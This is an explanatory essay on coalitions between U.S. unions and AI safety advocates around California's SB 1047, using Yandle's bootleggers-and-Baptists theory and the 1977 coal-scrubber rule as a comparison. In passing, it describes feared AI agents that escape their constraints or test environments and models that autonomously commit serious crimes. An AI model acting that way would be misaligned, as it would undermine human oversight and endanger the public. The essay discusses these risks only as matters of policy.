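# Coalitions between labor unions and AI safety advocates

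## What unions and AI safety advocates each want from AI law

Since 2024, U.S. labor unions and AI safety advocates have sometimes worked for the same AI bills, beginning with California's SB 1047. Unions want to protect their members' jobs, pay and control over work. AI safety advocates are groups that mainly aim to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Catastrophic harm here means mass casualties, or damage on that scale, from a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that an AI system causes or enables.

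Unions and AI safety advocates mostly want to regulate different companies. Most union bills bind employers, which use AI on their workers or in place of them. Safety bills bind developers, which build AI models, and usually only those that build frontier models, the most capable and costly models of their time. Google is both a developer and an employer, but a hospital chain that buys scheduling software is only an employer, so a frontier safety law would not cover it.

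### Unions, federations and the AFL-CIO's program

A union represents workers in particular trades or workplaces and bargains with their employers over contracts. The Teamsters organize drivers, SAG-AFTRA organizes screen actors, and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) organizes teachers, nurses and public employees. Members of the construction unions, or building trades, build data centers and power plants. Unions in a state pool their lobbying in a state federation. The California Federation of Labor Unions has more than 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members, according to its *About Us* page. The national federation, the AFL-CIO, had 65 unions representing nearly 15 million workers in April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). It lobbies, endorses candidates and adopts common positions, but it does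 not bargain for its unions, and they can still lobby for themselves.

Unions often take different positions on AI because it affects their trades so differently. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) found broad agreement among unions that AI needs guardrails and that workers should have a say in how employers introduce it. But the Teamsters were fighting driverless trucks, SAG-AFTRA had won contract terms on digital copies of actors, the United Auto Workers had said little, and the president of the electrical workers' union was celebrating a "historic opportunity" to grow.

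The nearest thing to a common program is the "Workers First Initiative on AI", which the AFL-CIO launched in October 2025 with eight principles. The text, AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), starts from collective bargaining and calls for employers to negotiate over new technology before they adopt it. Where AI cuts jobs, the federation wants advance notice, income support and retraining, but it does not specify who would pay. It also wants limits on automated decision systems, which are software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, discipline or fire. A human would have to review each such decision, and the worker could appeal it. Employers would need workers' consent to collect their data.

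Other parts of the program serve particular groups of members. Companies would have to get creative workers' consent and pay them before training AI on their work. Unions would help run AI training programs and take part in publicly funded AI research. Government agencies would refuse to buy unsafe AI systems and would negotiate with their own unions before installing any new system. The last principle covers discrimination by algorithms and the use of deepfakes to undermine elections.

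Some of these demands would also apply to AI developers. The AFL-CIO wants AI systems tested before and during use for dangers to workers and the public, protection for workers who report harms, and liability, with large fines, for AI companies as well as employers. But none of the eight principles concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control of AI. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California federation and co-chairs the AFL-CIO's state task force on AI, went well beyond them at the launch, calling unregulated AI an "existential threat to workers, the public and humanity" in the AFL-CIO press release.

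State federations turn such principles into bills. The California federation backed a package in February 2026 that the Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers* (2026) described in some detail:

- SB 947 would require human oversight when an employer uses an algorithm to justify disciplining or firing someone.
- SB 951 would require 90 days' notice to workers and to local and state governments before AI-related layoffs of 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce, whichever is less.
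- AB 1331 would let workers remove surveillance devices when they enter public bathrooms and certain employee-only areas, with a $500 penalty for employers who violate the rule.

All three bind employers. SB 951 also has a practical weakness, since some economists doubt that anyone can reliably tell whether AI was the main cause of a layoff.

### Safety advocates and what they ask of developers

The AI safety movement is smaller and newer than the labor movement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit. Encode began as a youth organization. The Future of Life Institute runs public campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington on a wider range of AI issues.

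Donors, many of them with technology fortunes, pay for most AI safety advocacy. The Center for AI Safety has received grants from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The head of a safety group has to keep the support of a board and a few large donors, whereas a union leader has to keep the support of members who pay dues and vote in union elections.

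AI safety groups have fairly specific fears. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, list AI systems that learn to improve themselves automatically, AI agents that escape their constraints and pursue their tasks in unintended ways, and the use of AI to create deadly pathogens. According to the same article, many computer scientists think such warnings are overblown.

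Because of those fears, the groups usually want developers to test frontier models before release, for instance to find out whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a computer network. They want each developer to publish a safety plan that states which test results would lead it to add safeguards or hold a model back, and they want an outside auditor to check whether the developer follows that plan. They also want developers to report incidents, such as the theft of a model or an agent's escape from its test environment, to a public agency within a fixed time. If a company's negligence contributes to a catastrophe, they want the victims or the state to be able to sue. SB 1047 contained some version of each of these requests.

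Another wing of the movement wants to pause AI development. The Future of Life Institute organized a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026, where Senator Bernie Sanders asked for a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator is operating. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler and AFT president Randi Weingarten among the scheduled speakers. Weingarten has since adopted much of this wing's position, calling in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026) for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks until "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified safeguards" exist. She made the call in her own name, and the AFL-CIO's eight principles contain nothing like it. Still, her call makes it harder to say that unions care only about the workplace.

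### Which demands the two camps share

| Demand | Whom it binds | Who pays | How the other camp sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Employers and developers | The company, mainly in legal costs | Shared |
| Outside audits | Developers in safety bills, employers in worker-side proposals | The company under audit | Shared, though the auditors would look for different things |
| State power to regulate AI | Congress and the president, who would leave state laws in force | Companies that have to follow several sets of rules | Shared |
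| Liability for harm | Developers and employers | The company at fault and its insurers | Partly shared |
| Notice of AI-related layoffs | Employers | Employers, who keep staff longer or delay the change | Safety advocates are indifferent |
| Human review of automated decisions | Employers | Employers, in managers' time | Safety advocates are indifferent |
| Testing of frontier models before release | Developers | Developers | Unions are mostly indifferent |
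| Published safety plans and incident reports | Developers | Developers | Unions are mostly indifferent |
| Slower data center construction | AI companies and builders | AI companies, and construction workers who lose jobs | The building trades are likely to oppose it |

Whistleblower protection is the easiest demand for unions and AI safety advocates to share, but they have different workers in mind. Unions are thinking of workers such as a nurse who reports a faulty diagnostic tool that the hospital bought, while safety advocates are thinking of engineers who report dangerous models at the companies developing them. A law protects both groups only if it defines reportable harm broadly enough.

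Unions and AI safety advocates agree less about audits than they appear to. The AFL-CIO's principles do not mention audits. Elsewhere on the labor side, the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal for routine audits of how AI affects home care workers. Those audits would examine hours, pay and access to clients, and would reveal almost nothing about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

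Unions and AI safety advocates both oppose preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, because they have only been able to pass laws in the states. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) carries a letter signed by the AFL-CIO, the service employees' union SEIU, and the AI safety groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, among others. The signers want federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter was delivered. The whole letter is about workers, so in this case the safety groups signed labor's text.

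Requiring notice of layoffs would not prevent a catastrophe, but a safety group can support it without giving anything up. The AFL-CIO asks for AI testing to protect "the public" as well as workers, which gives a union lobbyist grounds to support a frontier testing bill. But the federation mainly has in mind systems used in workplaces such as warehouses and hospitals, and its members would notice little change if a developer ran more tests for biological weapons.

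Unions and AI safety groups clearly conflict only over slowing data center construction, and even there only partly, because safety groups do not usually ask for it. Still, a long pause on frontier models would presumably mean fewer data centers. In an interview with Mueller in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, Shuler said she would not support a moratorium on building data centers.

Rob Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology industry group, opposes the union demands. He argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* that limits on AI-driven productivity would slow wage growth, so workers would ultimately bear the cost of bills that bind their employers.

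### How a California bill becomes law

Anyone can suggest a law in California, but only a legislator can introduce it. The legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the outside organization that proposes it, and often helps draft it, is its sponsor. Each legislator may introduce at most 35 bills in a two-year session, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*, so outside groups compete for a limited number of places.

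Lawyers in the Legislative Counsel's office write the bill's text. Disability Rights California's *How a Bill Becomes a Law* explains that the author and "other involved parties" then review it before introduction. This is the sponsor's best chance to shape the bill. Political scientists use the term "agenda setter" for whoever decides which proposal the others must accept or reject. At this stage that is the author, working closely with the sponsor. A group that joins later can ask for changes but starts from someone else's text.

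No committee may hear the bill until the 31st day after its introduction. Outside groups use the time to send letters, and committee staff write an analysis that lists the organizations supporting the bill. This list, called the bill's registered support, shows which groups took a position but not how hard each group worked. Before the hearing, groups with a stake in the bill try to settle amendments with the bill's author and committee staff. At the hearing, the author presents the bill and witnesses testify on both sides. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, the committee can then pass the bill, pass it with amendments, vote it down or place it in the suspense file.

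A bill that would cost the state money also has to pass the Appropriations Committee. The committee places costly bills on its suspense file and later decides them in a batch, with little or no testimony, so privately lobbying the committee's leaders matters more than providing witnesses. A bill that survives goes to the full house, where most bills need a simple majority, 21 of 40 senators or 41 of 80 Assembly members. At this stage, groups count votes and press undecided members.

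The second house repeats the process. If it amends the bill, the first house must vote to accept the changes. The governor then generally has 12 days to act, or 30 for the roughly 750 bills that arrive at the end of a session (Micheli, 2023, *How a Bill Becomes Law*). He can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without his signature. Two-thirds of both houses can override a veto but almost never do, so the last campaign over a contested bill is aimed at the governor alone. Gonzalez and Shuler began theirs early in 2026. That February, near the Capitol, union leaders warned Governor Gavin Newsom that inaction on AI could hurt his presidential ambitions.

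### What each camp brings

Unions bring members and political connections to a coalition. In 2024 they represented 2.67 million California workers, one in six, according to UCLA IRLE's *State of the Unions 2024* (2025). Shuler plans to send members to their state legislators through the central labor councils, which are local union bodies. Union lobbyists deal with the same legislators every year on wages, schools and health care, and Gonzalez is a former legislator herself. Unions also have influence with some Republicans. FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House* reported that Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, joined Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, in urging the White House to follow the AFL-CIO's principles.

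The Legislature twice passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters and their allies, to require human drivers aboard self-driving trucks, but Newsom vetoed it both times. Unions also represent a smaller share of workers in some of the sectors where AI may matter most. The Roosevelt Institute cites Brookings researchers who found that law, finance and office administration are among the sectors most exposed to AI and among the least unionized.

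Safety advocates can mobilize few voters, but they have people who understand the models, and in 2026 they could point to more than 1,300 computer scientists who had called on the industry to slow down. Their technical authority probably helps most in drafting and in committee, where someone has to define a frontier model and answer a developer's claim that a test is impossible. Donor money pays for that expertise and for lobbyists, and it lets a safety group work on one bill for a whole session without having to win raises for members, as a union must.

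## The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory and whom it describes

The best-known theory of alliances between a group with a moral aim and a group with money at stake comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. He named it after the bootleggers and Baptists who both supported laws that closed bars on Sundays. Critics of AI regulation have since used the theory, but whom they accuse with it depends on which group they consider the bootleggers.

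### How the theory works

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) starts from two things that surprised him in 1976, when he took a government job reviewing rules that federal agencies proposed. Many regulators knew quite a bit of economics, and some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. He had assumed that regulators imposed wasteful rules because they knew no economics, and that companies wanted the rules gone.

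Bruce Yandle came to think that regulators were choosing rules that made their own work easier and less risky. A simple, uniform rule leaves them less room for error and is easier to enforce, and a rule that spares an important legislator's local industry keeps them out of trouble. Industry and labor want protection "from competition, from technological change, and from losses that threaten profits and jobs".

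In the Sunday example, a state bans Sunday sales at bars and liquor stores. People who still want to drink that day buy from a bootlegger, who sells illegal liquor and has no legal competitors until Monday. Baptists want the same ban because they think it is wrong to drink on the Sabbath, and a legislator can cite them when voting for it. Officials are content too, since anyone can see whether a bar is open. Lee points out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have won the ban, and it is hard to imagine a legislator defending a vote to raise their profits.

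In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle writes that the Baptists give the law a public moral case, while the bootleggers stay out of sight and pass some of their expected profits to politicians. After the law passes, the Baptists monitor its enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to complain themselves about a bar that opens on Sunday.

The two groups can lobby separately without ever meeting, and a Baptist may know nothing about the bootlegger or despise him. They only have to prefer the same law to no law. Baptists might also support a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, because they want less competition, not less drinking. Yandle therefore expects the bootleggers, who have money at stake, to care about a rule's details and try to shape them, and the Baptists to care about its principle and provide the moral justification.

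Yandle is suspicious of rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, set stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, or exempt existing businesses. A company that owns the patent on a pollution control device, for instance, has little reason to support a rule that lets rivals cut pollution by a cheaper method.

Sometimes a plain restriction is enough to benefit a company it covers. In the early 1990s, federal and state rules to protect the northern spotted owl limited logging on 320,000 acres owned by the timber company Weyerhaeuser. But logging restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest, and lumber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter profit in 1992 rose 81 percent to $86.6 million. The company had hired biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. Environmentalists celebrated the same restrictions, but Yandle gives no indication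 that they coordinated with the company.

The theory's claim grew stronger over time. In 1983 Yandle wrote only that the theory best explained many episodes in the history of regulation. The Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience*, which presents a later version by Yandle and the economist Adam Smith, states that a regulation needs the support of both groups to emerge and endure. The stronger claim is easier to refute, since a lasting regulation with only one kind of supporter would count against it.

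### The coal-scrubber rule of 1977

Yandle's best example is a rule on power plants that came out of the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. *Clean coal/dirty air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) gives the fullest account of the rule, and its subtitle calls the act a "multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers". The case is especially useful here because a union was part of the alliance.

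Coal with more sulfur releases more sulfur dioxide when burned. A 500-megawatt plant without emission controls would emit about 92,000 tons a year from high-sulfur coal and under 8,000 from low-sulfur coal, according to *The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market*, a Congressional Budget Office study (Thomasian 1982). Western coal is mostly low in sulfur, but much of the coal in the Midwest and East is not, and most United Mine Workers members were in the East.

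In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTUs. Portney, in *How Not to Create a Job* (1982), explains that the agency chose this number so that eastern plants could keep burning local coal if they installed scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smokestack gas. Scrubbers could account for $200 million of the cost of a $1 billion plant, and utilities found that they could meet the limit more cheaply by bringing in western coal and building plants without scrubbers. This drew the attention of the Mine Workers and of members of Congress from Ohio, West Virginia and other eastern coal states.

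If every new plant needed a scrubber regardless of what it burned, utilities in the East and Midwest would have little reason to pay for western coal. Environmentalists wanted scrubbers for other reasons. Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*, which summarizes the law review article that became Ackerman and Hassler's book, explains that years of lawsuits over older plants had led environmentalists to settle on the scrubber as a known technology that could work everywhere. Western plants already burned clean coal, so scrubbers would push their emissions far below the legal limit and protect the clearest air in the country.

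Congress had to decide whether to lower the 1.2-pound ceiling and whether to require scrubbing at every new plant. Environmentalists would have liked both, but utilities and eastern coal interests opposed that combination, the most expensive one. Keeping the old ceiling with optional scrubbing would have preserved the incentive to buy western coal, so environmentalists and eastern coal interests opposed it. Ackerman and Hassler argue that the real choice was between a low ceiling with optional scrubbing and a high ceiling with mandatory scrubbing. The Mine Workers lobbied "arm-in-arm with the National Clean Air Coalition", and the low ceiling soon had no chance. A Sierra Club spokesman complained that cheap western coal was making it hard for eastern high-sulfur coal to find a market.

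The alliance settled for vaguer wording in the law, including language that favored "locally available coal", rather than asking Congress to require scrubbers explicitly. House staff filled the committee report with calls to protect eastern coal. According to Portney, the most important wording required plants to cut emissions by "technological" means and by a "continuous" percentage, because a plant can't meet a percentage requirement by switching fuels. The EPA's final rule, in 1979, kept the 1.2-pound ceiling and required new plants to remove 70 to 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, with the lower figure for plants that burned clean coal.

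Thomasian projected what this would cost by 2000, in 1980 dollars, and compared it with two alternatives. One was a return to the 1971 rule. The other would have let a new plant emit more if an older plant in the same state emitted correspondingly less.

| Rule | Utilities' sulfur dioxide in 2000 | Capital cost, 1980–2000 | Annual cost in 2000 | Western coal shipped east in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
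| 1971 rule | 22.8 million tons | $14.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 151 million tons |
| 1979 rule | 21.0 million tons | $33.4 billion | $14.1 billion | 127 million tons |
| Trading between old and new plants | 21.0 million tons | $14.7 billion | $10.8 billion | 149 million tons |

The 1979 rule would cut emissions by about 8 percent compared with the 1971 rule, at $2,411 per ton removed. Trading would achieve the same cut for $550 a ton. Portney used the study to calculate the cost of protecting miners' jobs. Compared with trading, the rule protected 10,603 mining jobs and added $3.4 billion a year to electricity bills, or about $320,000 per job per year, more than twelve times what a miner could expect to earn. Eastern coal interests still got less than they had hoped for, because western mines had lower costs and the rule could only slow the growth of their sales. Utilities in the East and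 Midwest had bought 22 million tons of western coal in 1979.

Smith and Randle, a current and a former member of an EPA policy staff writing in a private capacity, disputed Ackerman and Hassler's account of the rule in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981). They objected that Ackerman and Hassler had attacked the EPA's 1978 proposal, which would have required 90 percent removal everywhere, and had almost ignored the final rule. The final rule let plants burning clean coal remove less, which allowed a cheaper method called dry scrubbing. The EPA projected that emissions in 1995 would be 14 percent lower nationally under the final rule than under the 1971 rule, and at least 3 percent lower in every region.

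That matters because Ackerman and Hassler had claimed the rule would leave some populous areas with dirtier air. The 3 percent figure was for the Midwest and depended on dry scrubbing being as cheap as the EPA expected. Thomasian's later figures support Smith and Randle on national emissions, but also show Congress could have achieved the same reduction for much less money. The evidence that the rule was wasteful is stronger than the evidence that the alliance made the air worse.

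The allies soon split. *EPA bends to industry pressure on coal NSPS*, an article in Ecology Law Quarterly, describes the fight after 1977 as one between environmentalists and the coal industry and utilities. After the EPA issued the rule, the Sierra Club sued over the weaker requirement for clean coal and the Environmental Defense Fund sued over the 1.2-pound ceiling, according to the court opinion on Leagle. The Fund also charged that coal industry officials and the White House had influenced the ceiling through contacts outside the official record. The court rejected that charge, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Costle*, and upheld the sulfur dioxide standard. Yandle would roughly expect this split, since the two sides had agreed only on scrubbers and had never settled how clean the air should be.

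Later critics have worried more about the old plants that the rule didn't cover. Strict standards for new plants gave utilities a reason to keep old ones running, a point that Reason's *Political Pollution* credits to Ackerman and Hassler. The legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke estimate that old coal plants that ran longer than legislators expected caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, according to NYU Law's description of their book. The 1977 alliance isn't solely to blame, because Congress had exempted old plants from the new-plant standards in 1970.

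In 1990 Congress changed the form of regulation by capping utilities' total sulfur dioxide emissions and letting them trade allowances, so that each could look for the cheapest way to cut emissions (Burtraw and Swift, *A New Standard of Performance*, 1996). An EPA study of the response found that utilities sharply reduced the sulfur in their fuel, the method the alliance had tried to discourage.

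### Who the bootleggers would be in AI

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He casts people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and AI company executives as the bootleggers. He argues that the executives would profit from rules that keep out startups and open-source competitors. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes his prediction that the bootleggers will often get what they want: "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel".

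His best evidence was that some executives were asking for regulation. Fortune (2023) noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended licenses for AI systems above a certain capability, although he also said he opposed regulatory capture. A bootlegger would ask for licenses because a large company can afford the paperwork and a startup may not be able to. But someone who sincerely feared the technology might also ask for them, so the request alone doesn't show what Altman's motives were.

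Andreessen has a financial interest of his own, since his firm invests in technology startups, which would gain from light regulation. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* asks whether he and others who want faster AI development have sound judgment and are intellectually honest. The companies' opposition to an actual bill answers his theory more directly, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Frontier safety bills also reverse the pattern that makes Yandle suspicious, because they place most duties on the largest developers.

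The case for casting AI companies as the bootleggers would look stronger if a large developer had asked for a provision that its smaller rivals could not meet, such as a license with a high fixed cost, an exemption for models already on sale, or a required testing method that the developer owns. Drafts that its lobbyists sent to legislators would be good evidence of this. A company's public opposition to a bill is weaker evidence against the casting than it looks, since the company may attack a strict bill to get a mild one that it helped write.

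There is some basis for casting unions as the bootleggers. In his first article, Yandle names labor alongside industry among those who want protection from technological change. The Mine Workers fit this role well. The nearest parallel in AI is probably the driverless truck bill that Newsom vetoed twice, which would have kept Teamsters in work and which the union could defend on road safety grounds.

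The theory fits unions less easily when a bill addresses catastrophic risk. One would have to find a provision that protects jobs or pay, such as a duty to bargain before deploying a model, and then show that the union had asked for it. Tests for biological weapons don't protect any particular worker's job. A union might gain indirectly if the law delayed models that employers would use to cut staff, but supporting the bill for that reason would be odd when the union could sponsor a bill on layoffs. It might also support the bill as a favor to its author and expect the author's vote on a labor bill. Such an exchange is harder to rule out, because what the union gets in return would be in a different bill.

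The remaining candidates for the bootlegger role are the safety organizations, which need donors to stay worried about AI. Andreessen suggested this too, writing that people who receive salaries or grants to spread alarm about AI are probably bootleggers. But Yandle's bootlegger profits from the restriction itself, while a safety group's income depends on the problem, so a law that solved the problem could leave the group with less to raise money for. A safety group that did act like a bootlegger would presumably favor laws that create lasting work for people like its own staff, such as requirements for outside audits that only a few organizations can perform.

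Evidence for this casting would include a clause that sends money or contracts to the group, or a change in its position after a donor asked for one. A donor who owned shares in an AI developer and paid for a campaign against its rivals would be a bootlegger in the theory's usual sense. Dependence on grants shows very little by itself, because Baptist churches also pay their ministers. If being paid made someone a bootlegger, the theory's distinction between bootleggers and Baptists would disappear.

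### Where the theory stops helping

A material interest in a claim does not make the claim false. The Mine Workers gained from scrubbers, but scrubbers still removed sulfur dioxide. Thomasian had to estimate emissions and costs to find out whether the rule was a good one, and the union's motives did not affect the answer. Similarly, a union's interest in slowing automation has no bearing on whether a frontier model can help someone make a pathogen. That interest is a reason to check the union's arguments and read the bill's details closely.

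Unions also make moral claims, which are hard to fit into the theory because it puts morals and money in separate groups. A union leader who argues that workers should have a say over the machines they work with is making a claim about fairness, but having that say would also help her members. Weingarten's call for a pause on the most dangerous systems offers teachers no clear material gain. Yandle recognized part of the difficulty in 1999, when he described corn growers who defended their ethanol subsidy as a remedy for global warming. He treated them as bootleggers in "Baptist costumes", but that assumes the moral argument is always a disguise.

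The theory is also too easy to confirm. Nearly every law benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a bootlegger after a law has passed will find one. Yandle wrote that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", and Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, calls the pattern universal based on her own years in government. A fairer test would include bills that failed, and bills that had a moral case but no obvious profiteer.

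Some evidence also counts against the part about money. Samples (2010), reviewing Frank Baumgartner and colleagues' study of lobbying, reports that the resources of a group or coalition had little relation to whether it got its way. Samples worked at the Cato Institute, whose magazine published Yandle's 1999 article, so he had little reason to be hostile to the theory. The finding doesn't refute Yandle, since a bootlegger may succeed through good drafting or a well-placed legislator, as eastern coal partly did. But it does make the richer ally's money weak evidence that it controls the alliance.

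### Three tests for a bill

The theory becomes more useful when one puts it as questions about a particular bill, each of which could have the answer no.

**Does the bill contain what the materially interested party wants?** The answer has to identify a provision, who would gain from it, and how. In the coal case, the provision was the percentage requirement combined with the old ceiling. General approval of "guardrails" doesn't count, nor does a benefit that everyone shares, such as a lower risk of catastrophe.

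**Did that party shape the text?** Successive versions of a bill show when a provision appeared, and letters or interviews may show who asked for it. The evidence from the coal case is mixed. Environmentalists had settled on scrubbers through their own lawsuits, but the high ceiling and the wording about local coal served the eastern coal interests. A provision may also have been added to win one ally's support. Both allies then shaped the text, and a bargaining model describes the result better than Yandle's theory.

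**Would the party have joined without a gain?** Nobody can observe this directly, but the party's conduct on similar proposals is close evidence. Eastern coal interests opposed the version that paired mandatory scrubbing with a lower emissions ceiling, even though it would have cleaned the air more, so it seems safe to say that they joined for the market. For a union, the closest evidence is whether it supports bills that offer its members nothing at work. The actors' union supported SB 1047, which contained no protection for actors' jobs.

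## How the actors' union came to support SB 1047

In September 2024 SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers, urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a bill about weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own. The union wrote to him after the Legislature had finalized the text, and he vetoed the bill twenty days later. That summer the union was also lobbying for two AI bills that protected its members, so its support for SB 1047, from which it had nothing obvious to gain, can be compared with its work on those bills.

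### What the bill required and of whom

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which is not an AI safety group. At an April hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), Economic Security California Action's director, Teri Olle, spent her two minutes on the few companies that control computing power. Sunny Gandhi of Encode covered biological weapons and cyberattacks. The coalition therefore had a member that mainly objected to the size of the technology companies before any large union joined.

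The bill mainly covered developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. Encode told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that no publicly known model was yet that large. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection redefined in June as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
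- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that, acting on its own, does something that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill would have imposed no duties on a company that cloned an actor's voice with a smaller model, or on a studio that used the clone.

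Covered developers would have had to test their models for the ability to cause such harms and take steps to reduce the risk, as Senator Scott Wiener's office explained in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. They would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held a developer liable if its model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the maximum penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the threshold, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

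The bill also protected employees of AI developers who reported dangers, and it provided for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. It did not require developers to get a license before releasing a model. Wiener told senators in April that some people wanted licensing and that he had left it out.

Business groups still thought the bill was unworkable. At the same hearing, Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be liable for failing to block every harmful use of a model, even when someone else had deliberately broken its safeguards.

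### Which unions joined, and when

The Iron Workers were the first union to support SB 1047. Their California district council was the only union on the Senate Judiciary Committee's list of supporters in spring 2024, and most of the other supporters listed were AI safety groups and small technology companies. No union spoke for the bill at the hearing on April 23. Apart from Wiener and his two witnesses, the supporters who spoke were a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a start-up founder who was advising on the bill and a representative of the Future of Life Institute.

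By June 18 the Assembly committee's list included SEIU California, the state council of the service employees' union, but no longer the Iron Workers. The Iron Workers probably still supported the bill. The start-up Imbue had also dropped off the list, and the sponsors still counted both as supporters in September.

Neither list includes the California Federation of Labor Unions or the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which organizes grocery workers. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), published on the day of the veto by the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, names both but gives no date or statement from either.

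| Union | Earliest record of its support | Could the text still change? | Reasons given there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers, California district council | Senate committee's list, spring 2024 | Yes | None |
| SEIU California | Assembly committee's list, June 18 | Yes, four more rounds of amendments followed | None |
| SAG-AFTRA | Letter to Newsom, September 9 | No | Danger to the public, and its members' experience of AI |
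| UFCW | Sponsors' release, September 29 | Not by then, but it may have joined earlier | None |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Sponsors' release, September 29 | Not by then, but it may have joined earlier | None |

Committee staff quoted the sponsors at length but quoted neither of the unions on their lists of supporters. A union might appear on such a list after a serious internal debate or because a lobbyist did a quick favor. Only SAG-AFTRA and its members said enough in public for anyone to judge their motives.

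### From the union's own bills to the veto

SAG-AFTRA focused on two bills in the 2024 session about digital replicas, computer-made copies of a person's voice or likeness. AB 2602 bars contract terms that let a company use a replica in place of a performer's own work, unless the contract includes a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and a lawyer or union represented the performer. AB 1836 bars replicas of dead performers without the consent of their estates.

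The union sponsored both bills. Jodi Long, president of its Los Angeles local, testified in Sacramento on July 2, and the Senate Judiciary Committee passed AB 1836 by 11 votes to none, according to SAG-AFTRA. In late August the Senate passed AB 2602 by 37 to 1. The union called that bill one of its "top legislative priorities" in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024).

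Variety reported that the actors' union did not get involved while SB 1047 was in the Legislature and wrote to Newsom on September 9. By then the Assembly had passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia entry on the bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last amendment to August 22. The Legislature sent the finished bill to Newsom at 3 p.m. on the day of the union's letter.

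The union then asked its members on X to support the bill. On September 11, The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* made the union's letter to Newsom public. The National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women, had also written to him. SAG-AFTRA's letter described the bill's requirement to test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. It also discussed the union's members, some of whom had been depicted in pornographic deepfakes or had their likenesses stolen, and called the bill "a measured first step".

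On September 17, Newsom signed both replica bills at the union's headquarters in Los Angeles. According to SAG-AFTRA's account of the visit, its president, Fran Drescher, said that AI threatened workers in every industry and that no technology should enter society without "extreme caution".

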